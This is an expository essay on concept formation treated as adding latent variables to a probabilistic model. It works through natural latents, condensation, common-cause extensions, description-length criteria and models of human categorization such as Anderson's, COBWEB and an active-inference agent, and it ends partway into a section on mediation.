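# Concept formation as the introduction of latent variables

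## Observations, probability and latent variables

A latent variable is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but includes in its model of the world because it explains how observable things are related. Examples include the topic of a text, the bias of a coin and the temperature of a gas. On one account, concepts are latent variables, and forming a new concept means adding a latent variable to one's model. Two recent mathematical theories develop this idea: the theory of natural latents, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, and the theory of condensation, by Sam Eisenstat. Both start with an agent that already assigns probabilities to what it may observe, and give conditions that a good latent variable must meet.

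Someone who has the concept of a dog groups terriers and spaniels together even though they look different. This grouping is useful because it lets the person predict some observations from others. If they hear a bark from behind a fence, they expect an animal with four legs and a tail, though they can't see it. Neither grouping nor predicting seems to require a word. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of picking out possible referents before they hear the word.

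A latent variable can both group cases by its values and support predictions about them. One observation shifts the agent's probabilities for the latent's values, which in turn shifts what the agent expects of every other observation that depends on the latent. In machine learning, *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* also treats concepts in images, such as a dog's breed and the shape of its eyes, as discrete latent variables arranged in a causal hierarchy. Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat assume less, since their definitions use only probabilities and make no claim about causes.

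### Three words and a topic

Suppose a fair coin picks one of two topics, animals or tools. Three words then follow, each equally likely to be either of the topic's two words: cat or dog for animals, hammer or saw for tools. An agent sees the words but not the result of the coin flip. It might see "cat dog cat" or "saw saw hammer", but never a string that mixes the topics.

Probability theory models this agent's situation as a *probability space*, which consists of a set of possible outcomes, a collection of events (sets of outcomes) and a probability for each event. Here the outcomes are the sixteen strings that can occur, each with probability 1/16. A *random variable* is a function that assigns a value to every outcome. X₁ is the first word, X₂ the second and X₃ the third. The *joint distribution* of several variables gives a probability for every combination of their values. Four words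 in three positions make 64 conceivable strings, so the joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and X₃ assigns probability 1/16 to the 16 that can occur and zero to the other 48.

X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the agent's *observables*, the variables whose distribution it starts from. Their joint distribution is the agent's *predictive distribution*, which contains everything it expects about the words. Before reading anything, the agent gives "dog" in second place a probability of 1/4. After reading "cat" in first place, it raises that probability to 1/2 and lowers the probability of "saw" in second place to zero. Eisenstat calls observables "given variables" because the agent need not see them directly. In *Condensation*, an exposition of Eisenstat's theory, Demski (2025) suggests thinking of them as questions the agent cares about, and allows them to include variables that the agent has merely come to believe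 in.

Two variables are *independent* when the probability of every pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities. The words are not independent. "Cat" in first place and "dog" in second place each have probability 1/4, which gives a product of 1/16, but the pair has probability 1/8. Variables are *conditionally independent* when the product rule holds after fixing the value of some further variable. When the topic is animals, "cat" and "dog" each have probability 1/2, and the pair has probability 1/4, which equals the product. The rule also holds for the other pairs of values and for the three words taken together, so within a topic, the agent learns nothing about the other words from reading one.

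Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, measures how much dependence there is. Demski retraces the reasoning behind the measure. How much a storage device can hold depends only on how many distinguishable states it has. Two notebooks together hold the sum of what each holds, while the number of their joint states is the product, and the logarithm is the function that turns products into sums. An event of probability p counts like one of 1/p equally likely events, so it carries log₂(1/p) bits. The *entropy* of a variable is the average of this over its values:

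H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

A weather record from Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, shows why one can read entropy as a length. If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the codes 0, 10 and 11 take 1.5 digits a day on average, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Shannon proved that no code can have an average length below the entropy. (Codes cannot always reach the bound one day at a time. With three equally likely kinds of weather the entropy is about 1.58 bits, and an efficient code has to mix several days together.)

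In the three-word example every case is equally likely, so each entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible cases. One word has four possible values and an entropy of 2 bits. Two words have eight possible pairs of values and an entropy of 3 bits. All three words have sixteen possible combinations and an entropy of 4 bits.

*Conditional entropy* is the entropy that remains in one variable, on average, once the agent knows another: H(X₂ | X₁) = H(X₁, X₂) − H(X₁) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. After reading the first word, the agent knows the topic but not which of that topic's two words the second will be. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable lowers the entropy of another, on average: I(X₁; X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁, X₂) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. Any two of the words have one bit of mutual information.

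Every pair of words shares the same bit. After the agent has read X₁, X₂ and X₃ have one bit of entropy each and two bits jointly, so they have nothing further in common. The separate entropies of the three words add up to 6 bits, while their joint entropy is 4, because the sum includes the topic's bit three times instead of once.

### Adding a variable without changing a prediction

An agent that stores only a list of sixteen strings and their probabilities does not yet have a separate variable for the topic. What would it have to do to get one?

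Write x for a complete set of values of the observables and P(x) for the predictive distribution. For each x, the agent chooses probabilities P(λ | x) for the values λ of a new variable Λ, and sets

P(x, λ) = P(x) P(λ | x).

Summing P(x, λ) over all λ gives P(x) for any choice of P(λ | x). Introducing λ therefore leaves the agent's predictions about the observables unchanged, while adding beliefs about how λ relates to the other variables.

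In the general definition, which also covers infinite spaces, introducing a latent variable means extending the space of outcomes on which the observables are defined and defining one more random variable on the extended space. *Probability Space Extensions and Relative Products*, a post on a mathematics blog, defines an *extension* of a probability space Ω as a second space Ω′ with a map π from Ω′ to Ω that preserves probabilities, so that P′(π⁻¹E) = P(E) for every event E in Ω. Each old variable X carries over to the new space as X*(ω′) = X(π(ω′)) and keeps its distribution. The post first copies the old events into the new space, which changes nothing of substance, and then adds events that had no counterpart in the old space. Any really new variable is defined using these added events.

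When a person acquires a concept, their vocabulary and their forecasts tend to change together, but this definition counts only the change of vocabulary as introducing a latent. For example, suppose an agent treats flips of a coin as independent, each with probability 0.5 of heads, and so gives two heads a probability of 0.25. If it comes to suspect that the coin has some unknown bias, it gives two heads a higher probability, so its forecasts change as well as its vocabulary. The definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "learning a concept", but the restriction is useful because if two agents make identical forecasts and still have different latents, their evidence about the observables cannot explain the difference.

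The topic can be defined without extending the probability space, because the event "the topic is animals" is the event "the first word is cat or dog", which the original space already contains. An agent that adds the topic therefore only names a distinction it could already draw. The topic T is a function of each word separately, T = f(X₁) = f(X₂) = f(X₃), where f sends cat and dog to animals and hammer and saw to tools. So H(T | X₁) = 0, and every P(λ | x) is either 0 or 1.

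### A coin with one of two biases

Many latents cannot be defined as events in the agent's original space. Suppose someone picks a coin whose bias (its probability of heads) is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and flips it repeatedly. The agent sees the flips but is never told the bias. Either coin can produce any finite sequence of heads and tails, so no event in a space made up of a few flips is equivalent to "the bias is 0.8", and the agent has to enlarge the space to represent the bias.

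Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó (2008), in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, give a construction that does this in general for a pair of correlated events. Make two copies of the original space and divide the probability of each original outcome between them. The new event is simply "being in the first copy". For two flips of the coin, the division looks like this:

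| Flips | Probability in the old space | Share in the copy "bias 0.8" | Share in the copy "bias 0.2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| heads, tails | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| tails, heads | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| tails, tails | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

In each row, the two right-hand columns add up to the old probability. The flips are independent within each copy but not in the old space, where two heads have probability 0.34 rather than the 0.25 that independence would require.

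Before any flip, the probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. After one head, Bayes' rule gives the bias of 0.8 a probability of (0.5 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0.8, and the probability that the next flip is heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second head raises the probability of the higher bias to about 0.94 and the probability of heads on the third flip to about 0.76. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the higher bias by four, and each tail divides them by four, so one head followed by one tail returns the probabilities to their starting values. The flips don't influence one another. Each flip changes the forecast for the next by changing the probabilities of the two biases, much as hearing the bark led the agent to infer "dog" and then expect a tail.

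The bias initially has an entropy of 1 bit. One flip reduces this to 0.72 bits on average, and ten flips reduce it to about 0.07. No finite number of flips reduces it to zero, since even ten heads in a row leave odds of about a million to one. A single word, by contrast, removes all uncertainty about the topic. Two flips also share only about 0.1 bits of information, whereas two words share a full bit.

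Demski also uses the larger space to express the idea that a new concept need not be definable in terms of the old ones. "Bias" adds something to what the agent takes the world to contain, rather than abbreviating any statement about the flips seen so far. This is so even though the agent's forecasts for the flips have not changed.

Concepts of ordinary physical things look more like the bias than like the topic. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a drone whose camera and laser scanner record its surroundings. The sizes and shapes of nearby objects are latent causes of the recordings. The paper divides a model's variables into observables and latents relative to one agent facing one decision, so "latent" describes the agent's access to a variable, not how much the agent knows about it. Two agents may receive the same camera feed, with the same shapes latent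 for both, and one may still guess the shapes far better.

Observables can be related even less directly to latent variables. *Research directions in condensation* describes a bag of dice, each with its own random bias, in which every observable can be the sum of rolls from two different dice. No observable shows a single roll, let alone a bias. But if each die contributes to enough of the sums, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the sums together still carry good information about every bias.

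### Many latents for the same predictions

Because any P(λ | x) can be chosen, the predictive distribution does not determine the latent variable. The table lists five that an agent could add to the three-word example. For each, it gives the entropy of the new variable, the joint entropy of the three words given that variable, and the sum of the words' individual entropies given that variable. The last two figures are equal exactly when the words are independent given the new variable.

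| New variable | Its entropy | Left in the words jointly | Left in the words singly, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| the topic | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| a copy of the first word | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| the topic together with an unrelated coin flip | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| a copy of all three words | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In all five models, each of the sixteen strings has probability 1/16, so an observer could not tell from the agents' forecasts which model any of them was using.

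Requiring that the words be independent given the latent rules out the constant, which explains nothing, but not the other four. The copy of the first word meets this requirement because the first word reveals the topic. Wentworth and Lorell use a simpler version of the same observation, that any two observables are independent given either one of them. The copy of everything meets the requirement because words the agent already knows are constants, and constants are independent of each other. For repeated coin flips, Demski calls the corresponding latent a "cheat table", a list of which flips land heads, and contrasts it with the bias, which contains only what the flips have in common.

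The cheat table also explains a theorem that looks surprising at first. *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1981) shows that some hidden variable makes a collection of two-valued observables conditionally independent exactly when the observables have a joint distribution. This condition can fail in quantum mechanics, where the question arose, because some sets of measurements have no joint distribution. An agent that starts with a predictive distribution meets the condition automatically. Conditional independence alone is therefore always achievable for such an agent, and it learns nothing about the world from the fact that some latent achieves it.

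The trouble also arises with candidates less silly than copies. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's definition, on which an event C is a common cause of two positively correlated events A and B if A and B are independent both given C and given the absence of C, and C raises the probability of each. They show that every such correlation admits a two-parameter family of possible common causes. One can pick P(A | C) and P(B | C) freely between certain minimum values and 1, and the remaining probabilities follow.

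With A as heads on the first flip and B as heads on the second, both minimum values are 0.68. Choosing 0.8 for both gives back the coin with biases 0.8 and 0.2. Choosing 1 for both gives a different model, in which the coin has two heads with probability 9/34 (about 0.26) and otherwise lands heads 32 per cent of the time. Both models give one head a probability of 0.5 and two heads a probability of 0.34, so an agent that will only ever see two flips has no evidence to prefer either. They differ on a third flip, because after two heads the probability of another is 0.76 under the original model and 0.85 under the rival. Extra observables rule out some rivals of this sort, but the cheat table fits any number of flips. Similar ambiguity underlies the impossibility results on recovering latents from data.

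Hofer-Szabó and colleagues prove that any finite set of correlations in a classical probability space acquires common causes in a suitable extension of that space. They conclude that finding a probability space in which finitely many correlations lack common causes does not refute Reichenbach's principle (that correlated events without a direct causal link have a common cause), since the space may just be too small. *Causation, Measurement Relevance and No-conspiracy in EPR* (2009) objects to reading more into the proof, and the objection seems right. Enlarging the space may be merely formal, and in many cases the new events may have no physical meaning. The theorem shows that common causes cannot be ruled out, but it does not establish that any exist.

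That paper adds that although each correlation can have its own common cause in some extension, a single event is not guaranteed in general to be the common cause of several correlations at once. This difference matters for concepts. The topic is a shared common cause, because one yes-or-no distinction accounts for the dependence between every pair of the three words. Most collections of correlated variables have no single distinction that accounts for all their correlations.

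Stronger requirements on a latent can be met only for some distributions of the data. *Some Remarks on Hidden Variables and the EPR Paradox* states a theorem of Suppes and Zanotti about two variables X and Y that take the values 1 and −1 and are exchangeable, meaning that "1, then −1" is as probable as "−1, then 1". Suppose that, at each value of the latent, X and Y must be uncorrelated and have the same expected value, as two flips of a coin do given its bias. Such a latent exists if and only if the correlation between X and Y is not negative.

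One half of the theorem has a short proof. Let m(λ) be the expected value that X and Y share when the latent has the value λ. Then the average of XY is the average of m(λ)², and the covariance of X and Y is the variance of m(λ), which cannot be negative. For the two-bias coin, with heads as 1 and tails as −1, m(λ) is 0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.36. The flips agree with probability 0.68 and disagree with probability 0.32, so their covariance is also 0.36.

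If we turn over one red card and one black card in random order, the colours are exchangeable but always opposite. No latent variable can make the two draws independent and identically distributed, as a bias does, though the cheat table still makes them independent. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* makes a similar point about physics, where a hidden variable has content beyond the joint distribution of the observables once additional assumptions are imposed on it. A theory of concepts also needs extra conditions, because without them the claim "there is a latent variable behind these observations" is true of any observations.

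All of this depends on an earlier choice of observables. Someone could instead record each of the sixteen strings with one entry for the kind of thing (animal or tool) and then, for each position, an entry for whether the word is the alphabetically earlier or later of its kind. "Cat dog cat" becomes "animal, earlier, later, earlier". The outcomes and their probabilities are the same as before, and the record still has 4 bits of entropy. But the topic is now an observable, and the four entries are independent, with one bit each, so there is no dependence left for a latent to explain. Demski says Eisenstat avoids the word "observable" partly because factoring experience into variables already puts a conceptual frame on it. Wentworth and Lorell openly assume that their two agents can agree on some way of dividing up what they observe. The theories therefore take a first division of experience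 as given and explain how further concepts arise from it.

Wentworth and Lorell connect the surplus of latents with an older problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two theories can make all the same testable predictions and still differ completely in their internal structure. They also note that this causes little trouble in practice. For example, people can communicate through language, which they could hardly do if each speaker had made a private choice from the table above. So people presumably choose their latents by some standard besides predictive accuracy, and a theory of concept formation has to specify that standard.

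The first question is when an agent should add a latent variable at all. The list of sixteen strings already yields every forecast that the topic yields, and the 0.68 probability of a second head is 0.34 divided by 0.5, a calculation that does not require a bias. Adding the variable therefore does not improve forecasts from the same distribution, so any benefit must be of another kind. The second question is which latent variable to add, since the topic, the topic with a useless coin flip attached, and a full copy of the data all fit the same predictions equally well.

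## When data justify adding a latent variable

Few agents start with a settled predictive distribution. An agent with limited experience has to choose among models that make different forecasts and contain different numbers of latent variables. As it gathers more observations, they can favour a model with more latent variables than the one it was using.

The standard way to compare such models is by *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a model gives to the data after averaging over all possible values of its latents. The averaging matters because if the agent instead scored each model using its best-fitting latent values, adding a latent could never lower the score. A marginal likelihood P corresponds to a *description length* of log₂(1/P), the number of bits that an efficient code based on the model needs to record the data. A new latent is worth adding when it shortens this description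 by more bits than it takes to specify the latent.

### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose an agent has two batches of ten coin flips and wants to know whether a single bias explains both. Before seeing any flips, it treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For n flips with h heads in a particular order, averaging over the bias p gives

P = ∫₀¹ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dp = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, h)],

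where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the n flips are heads. One can read this as a message in two parts. The sender states how many heads there were, which takes log₂(n + 1) bits because all n + 1 counts are equally likely, and then states which flips they were, which takes log₂ C(n, h) bits. With one shared bias, the sender treats the data as a single run of twenty flips. With two biases, the sender describes each batch separately.

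| Heads in the two batches | Model | Bits for the number of heads | Bits for which flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | one shared bias | 4.39 | 17.50 | 21.89 |
| 9 and 1 | two biases | 6.92 | 6.64 | 13.56 |
| 5 and 5 | one shared bias | 4.39 | 17.50 | 21.89 |
| 5 and 5 | two biases | 6.92 | 15.95 | 22.87 |

A second bias always adds about 2.5 bits to the first part of the message. When the batches have 9 heads and 1 head, it shortens the second part by about 10.9 bits, and the total falls from 21.9 bits to 13.6. When both batches have 5 heads, it shortens the second part by only about 1.5 bits, and the total rises from 21.9 bits to 22.9, so a single bias is better.

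Each bit of difference doubles the odds between the models. An agent that began with even odds would favour two biases by about 320 to 1 in the lopsided case, and one bias by about 2 to 1 in the balanced case. If the agent had instead given the second bias a prior probability of only one in a hundred, the lopsided flips would still favour two biases, but only by about 3 to 1.

Adding the first bias can also increase the number of bits needed. An agent that assumes the coin is fair has no latent and needs exactly 20 bits for any twenty flips. With one shared bias, the balanced flips take 21.9 bits, so they justify no latent, unlike the lopsided flips, which justify two.

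With more data, smaller differences become worth representing. If two batches of ten flips have 6 heads and 4 heads, encoding them with two biases takes 22.3 bits, and with one bias it takes 21.9. With the same proportions in batches of a thousand, two biases take about 1,951 bits, one takes about 2,005, and a fair coin takes 2,000. The reduction from using two biases grows in proportion to the number of flips, but the number of bits needed to state a count of heads grows only with the logarithm of the number of flips.

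This accounting also removes the apparent advantage of the cheat table, the latent that lists every flip. In *Condensation*, Demski gives the example of the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a fixed file of Wikipedia text. An entrant could put the whole text in the decompression program and leave the compressed file empty. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the lengths of computer programs, prevents this by adding the length of the decompression program to that of the compressed file. Likewise, a table of twenty flips fully describes the data, but it takes 20 bits to state, so it saves nothing compared with having no latent.

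### Categories without a fixed number

The flips were already sorted into batches, but more often an agent has to work out both how many groups there are and which observations belong together. The number of possible groupings grows from 5 for three objects to 115,975 for ten (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010, *Rational approximations to rational models*).

The *Chinese restaurant process* assigns a prior probability to every such division. Its name comes from a picture of customers who enter a restaurant one by one and either join an occupied table or start a new one. After n objects have found their categories, the next object

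- joins an existing category with m members with probability m/(n + a), and
- starts a new category with probability a/(n + a).

The number a is positive and fixed in advance, and larger values produce more categories. The first object always starts a category, since n is zero. If a = 1, the second object joins that category with probability 1/2. Three objects all end up in one category with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and in three separate categories with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. A new object is more likely to join a large category than a small one, but the chance that it starts a new category never reaches zero. With a = 1, the expected number of categories is about 2.9 after ten objects, 5.2 after a hundred and 7.5 after a thousand.

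These are only prior probabilities. When the agent observes an object's features, it multiplies the prior probability of each option by the probability of those features under that option, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the three-word example, suppose an agent reads several strings without knowing that there are topics. It assumes that each category has its own unknown probabilities for the four words, and at first it considers all such sets of probabilities equally likely. If a category so far contains m words, w of which are "cat", the next word from that category is "cat" with probability (w + 1)/(m + 4).

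The first string, "cat dog cat", starts a category. The table gives the update for the next three strings with a = 1, assuming the agent places each string in its most probable category before reading the next.

| New string | Option | Prior | Probability of the words | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog cat dog | join the first category | 1/2 | 1/28 | 0.68 |
| | start a new category | 1/2 | 1/60 | 0.32 |
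| saw hammer saw | join the first category | 2/3 | 1/660 | 0.15 |
| | start a new category | 1/3 | 1/60 | 0.85 |
| hammer saw hammer | join the first category | 2/4 | 1/660 | 0.05 |
| | join the second category | 1/4 | 1/28 | 0.64 |
| | start a new category | 1/4 | 1/60 | 0.30 |

After four strings, the agent has one category for animals and another for tools, though nobody told it how many categories to expect. Each new category adds a latent variable consisting of its word probabilities, and each string has its own latent variable that records its category.

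This is compatible with the definition on which adding a latent leaves the predictive distribution unchanged, because an agent that uses the Chinese restaurant process has a single predictive distribution from the start. That distribution averages over every possible division of every possible sequence of strings, and reading a string only changes the probabilities of these divisions. The agent therefore infers the number of categories in use, and it "adds" a category when it comes to believe in a division that contains one more. The possible categories were all in the agent's prior already, much as the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning a concept presupposes having it.

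### Anderson's model and human learners

The psychologist John Anderson independently arrived at the same prior in his rational model of categorization (1991), which derives people's categories from what would best predict unseen features. His parameter is the coupling probability c, the prior chance that two objects share a category, so a = (1 − c)/c. The model treats a verbal label as one more feature of an object. If an experimenter calls a shape a "DAX", the model predicts that label for a new shape the same way it predicts colour or size.

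Anderson's model includes two older theories as extreme cases. *Prototype* theories hold that people compare a new object with a category's central tendency, which corresponds to one cluster for each label. *Exemplar* theories hold that people compare it with each stored example, which corresponds to one cluster for each object. The model also allows anything in between, depending on the data.

An exact calculation has to consider every division of the objects, so Anderson used a shortcut that puts each object in its most probable category when it arrives and never moves it, as in the table of strings. Sanborn and colleagues compared this with a *particle filter*, which picks each object's category at random according to the posterior probabilities. Each particle is one division of the objects, extended as new objects arrive. A filter with a single particle commits to one division, as Anderson's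 algorithm does, while a filter with many particles approximates the probabilities of all the divisions.

Both methods fit several classic experiments well. In one by Medin and Schaffer, people learned six items with four two-valued features and a label, then rated old and new items. The correlation with their ratings was 0.95 for Anderson's algorithm and 0.90 for the single-particle filter. On Nosofsky's experiments with twelve colours that varied in brightness and saturation, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97. The one clear failure in the first experiment was that people rated one new item differently from two others at the same distances from the training items, while the models gave all three about the same rating.

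Experiments by J. D. Smith and Minda bear more directly on when people add a category. Each of their two labelled groups contained an outlier that looked more like the other group's members. People mislabelled the outliers at first and learned the right labels with practice. Anderson's algorithm didn't reproduce this in individual runs, because the first placement of an outlier almost always determined its later ones. In the particle filter, a later copy of the outlier could by chance start a new category. Further copies tended to join that category because they matched it very closely, and the predicted label then improved. The single-particle filter fitted the combined data better than Anderson's algorithm at all eighty parameter settings that Sanborn and colleagues tried.

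The order in which objects arrive makes no difference to an exact calculation under the Chinese restaurant process, because the probability of a division depends only on the sizes of its categories. Order can affect methods that approximate this calculation, and it also affects people. Anderson and Matessa showed forty people the same sixteen objects in one of two orders, which emphasised different features in the first eight objects. When asked to sort all sixteen into two equal groups, 25 of the forty (62.5 per cent) divided them by a feature that their order had emphasised. Anderson's algorithm always did so, the single-particle filter did so in 63 per cent of runs, and a filter with a hundred particles did so in 52 per cent.

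With forty participants, the human figure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the match between 62.5 and 63 per cent is weaker evidence than its closeness suggests. The figure is precise enough to reject Anderson's prediction that everyone follows the order, but not to distinguish a model with one particle from one with a hundred.

Good fits to the classic experiments also don't show that people form categories according to the Chinese restaurant process. The model in *SUSTAIN* (Love, Medin and Gureckis, 2002) starts with a simple category structure and adds a cluster after a surprise, such as learning that a bat is a mammal instead of a bird. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) presents another theory and reports that it explains findings from classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's model. In all these models, experience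 determines how many categories a learner uses. The experiments support that idea better than they support any particular penalty for adding a category.

### Categories that help with guessing

Fisher (1987), in *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering*, took a different measure of a category's worth. His program COBWEB builds a tree of categories from unlabelled objects and scores a division into n categories by *category utility*, which Gluck and Corter had devised to predict which categories people prefer:

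CU = (1/n) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [Σᵢⱼ P(Aᵢ = vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − Σᵢⱼ P(Aᵢ = vᵢⱼ)²].

Here Cₖ is a category, Aᵢ is an attribute and vᵢⱼ is one of its possible values. The squared probabilities describe someone who guesses each value as often as it occurs. They choose a value of probability p with probability p, and that choice is right with probability p, so they guess the value correctly with probability p². Category utility is the expected number of extra attributes they guess correctly when they know an object's category, divided by the number of categories.

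For the three-word strings, a guesser who doesn't know the topic gets 0.75 words right on average, and one who knows it gets 1.5. The topic's category utility is this gain divided by the number of categories, 0.75/2, or about 0.38. Sorting strings by their first word raises the average to 2 correct guesses but needs four categories, so it scores 0.31. Giving every string its own category makes all three guesses correct but scores 0.14. Dividing by the number of categories penalizes extra categories, much as the bits for an extra bias do in a description length. But category utility depends only on proportions, so batches with 6 and 4 heads score the same as batches with 600 and 400. A description length would justify the split only for the larger batches.

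When a new object arrives, COBWEB compares four changes at each level of its tree: putting the object in the best existing category, creating a category for it, merging the two best categories, and splitting the best category into its subcategories. Merging and splitting let the program recover when the first objects are unrepresentative. The result can still depend on the order in which objects arrive, because COBWEB improves a single tree step by step and can stop at a local optimum.

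Fisher ran COBWEB on US senators' records on fourteen key votes from 1985. Without party data, it divided the senators into groups that roughly matched liberals and conservatives, and a smaller group within the conservatives roughly matched southern Democrats. No group had a vote that all its members shared, so a definition by necessary and sufficient conditions would have missed these groups. Fisher also tested COBWEB on 47 cases of soybean disease, each described by 35 attributes. It recovered the four diseases that experts had diagnosed, although it needed three passes through the data.

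A further test measured how well the soybean categories predicted attributes of unseen cases. After seeing half the cases, COBWEB predicted 87 per cent of attribute values correctly, averaged over all attributes, compared with 74 per cent for always guessing the most common value. The gain was largest for attributes that depended strongly on others. Accuracy on diagnosis rose from 36 to 100 per cent, but for four attributes the categories did worse than the simple guess.

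Fisher said that COBWEB "should not be regarded as a cognitive model", but he and others later used its principles to model cognition. Fisher and Langley extended the approach to typicality, people's tendency to treat some members of a category as better examples than others. Lian, Varma and MacLellan (2024) report in *Cobweb* that earlier studies also captured basic-level effects, such as people recognising something as a bird faster than as an animal or a robin. They add that the program had not yet been evaluated more broadly as a model of human categorization.

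### An agent with spare categories

Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, simulated an agent that adds and removes categories. Active inference is a theory of the brain in which perception, learning and action all reduce a quantity called variational free energy. Free energy sets a bound on marginal likelihood, so reducing it indirectly favours models that make the agent's observations probable.

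Each animal the agent saw was large or small, was grey or colourful, and had wings or gills. Each of the eight combinations was a different animal, such as a hawk or a minnow. The agent's model had eight slots for kinds of animal. An unused slot predicted every feature with nearly equal probability. When no familiar animal explained an observation well, the agent assigned the observation to an unused slot and learned the new animal's features by counting. Smith and colleagues call this only "effective" expansion because the number of slots never changes.

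During learning, the agent received no feedback about which animal it had seen. When it started without knowledge of one of the eight animals, it learned to name that animal correctly every time. When it lacked knowledge of two, it averaged 98.75 per cent accuracy. When it lacked knowledge of all four birds, it did well in six of eight runs. In the other two, it failed to learn one bird, for example by treating parrots and hawks as a single kind of large bird. An agent that started with no knowledge of any animal averaged about 81 per cent, while one that could already tell birds from fish scored 93 to 98 per cent in seven of eight runs.

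The agent also avoided needless additions in these tests. After eighty encounters with seven animals it already knew, it still had not used its eighth slot, which it filled only when a hawk appeared.

Removing categories was harder. After the agent had learned from scratch, a procedure called Bayesian model reduction compared the evidence for its full model with the evidence for models with fewer animal categories. The procedure found the right number in 80 of 100 runs with five animals and 56 of 100 with seven, but never with two or three. With three animals, it kept only two categories in 89 runs. With two, it failed because the agent had learned several duplicate categories for "bird" and "fish", which the procedure kept. When Smith and colleagues gave the agent the correct features of every animal in advance, model reduction always found the right number, so the errors came mainly from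 what the agent had learned.

These results come from simulations of a very small world and include no comparison with human learners. Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022) went on to study a deeper, hierarchical model, also in simulation, in *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*.

### Short codes without concepts

A code can exploit regularities in data without representing them separately. In *Condensation*, Demski points out that the shortest program that outputs some data (its length is the data's Kolmogorov complexity) may just as well be "an incomprehensible mess" as the beautiful scientific theory many people expect, because shortness is the only criterion. He imagines Alice, who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most are starlings, she can save ink by naming the species only when the bird is not a starling. A fully compressed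 diary would be even shorter, but she would typically have to decompress it before she could look up a single visit.

The three-word strings show the problem on a small scale. An optimal code gives each of the sixteen strings a different four-digit binary number. In one such code, the first digit t gives the topic, and the digits u, v and w say which of the topic's two words stands in each position. Now replace these digits with four others, where ⊕ gives 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they agree:

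t ⊕ u, u ⊕ v, v ⊕ w, u ⊕ v ⊕ w.

The new code is just as short and loses no information, but no single digit gives the topic. A reader has to combine the first, third and fourth digits to find it, and knowing only two of these gives no information about the topic. Most optimal codes also lack a digit that gives the topic. For a code picked at random from all the ways to assign four-digit numbers to the sixteen strings, the chance that one of its digits gives the topic is 8 in 12,870, or about 1 in 1,600.

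Marginal likelihood gives the same score to all latents that imply the same predictive distribution, so it can't be used to choose among them. An agent can also count the bits needed to encode the latent itself, as a two-part message does, but the parts of a short message still need not correspond to separate concepts. Compression can therefore justify using latents without determining how to divide information among them.

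A defender of compression could reply that real learners don't search through all possible codes. Anderson's model considers only divisions of objects into categories, COBWEB only trees of categories, and the active-inference agent has only its eight slots. The best model in any of these classes has separate categories because every model in the class does. This reply is good but incomplete. COBWEB recovered the four soybean diseases, which shows that such restrictions can lead to categories that experts also use.

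But it assumes that someone has already chosen a suitable class. In Anderson's model, each object belongs to exactly one category, and features are independent within a category. Suppose the three-word strings also came in either English or French, regardless of topic. A model with a single list of categories would need separate ones for English animals, French animals, English tools and French tools, none of which is the concept "animal". A class that allowed two separate latent variables could represent topic and language directly, but nothing in the first class would lead the agent to switch to it.

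The agent learned the eight simulated animals as concepts because its model class provided eight slots, rather than because the concepts shortened its description of what it saw. The animals cover all eight combinations of three two-valued features, and they appeared equally often in the main learning tests, so the features were independent of one another. Naming one of the eight animals takes 3 bits, and so does listing its three features. The concepts therefore save nothing on the data, and the agent also has to learn what each animal looks like.

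Demski would rather change the objective than restrict the models. In Eisenstat's theory of condensation, the objective is to minimise the information an agent must retrieve to answer the questions it faces, so it helps to keep the information needed for different questions separate. The theory has its own assumptions, notably that several questions can arrive at once and that the agent retrieves everything marked as relevant to any of them. Demski finds these hard to justify except by the results they make possible.

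## One latent variable for what several observations share

According to Wentworth and Lorell, a good latent should contain everything the observables share and nothing that only one of them contains. They illustrate this with a drawing game. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She makes a copy, erases its purple lines and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines. Carol watches Alice draw and wants to predict Bob's picture while remembering as little as possible, so she should remember only the green lines.

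If Carol remembered Alice's whole picture, she would predict Bob's just as well, but she would waste memory on the purple lines. If she remembered only half of the green lines, everything in her memory would appear in both pictures, but she would fail to predict the other half.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if the observables X₁, …, Xₙ are independent given its value:

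P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × … × P(xₙ | λ).

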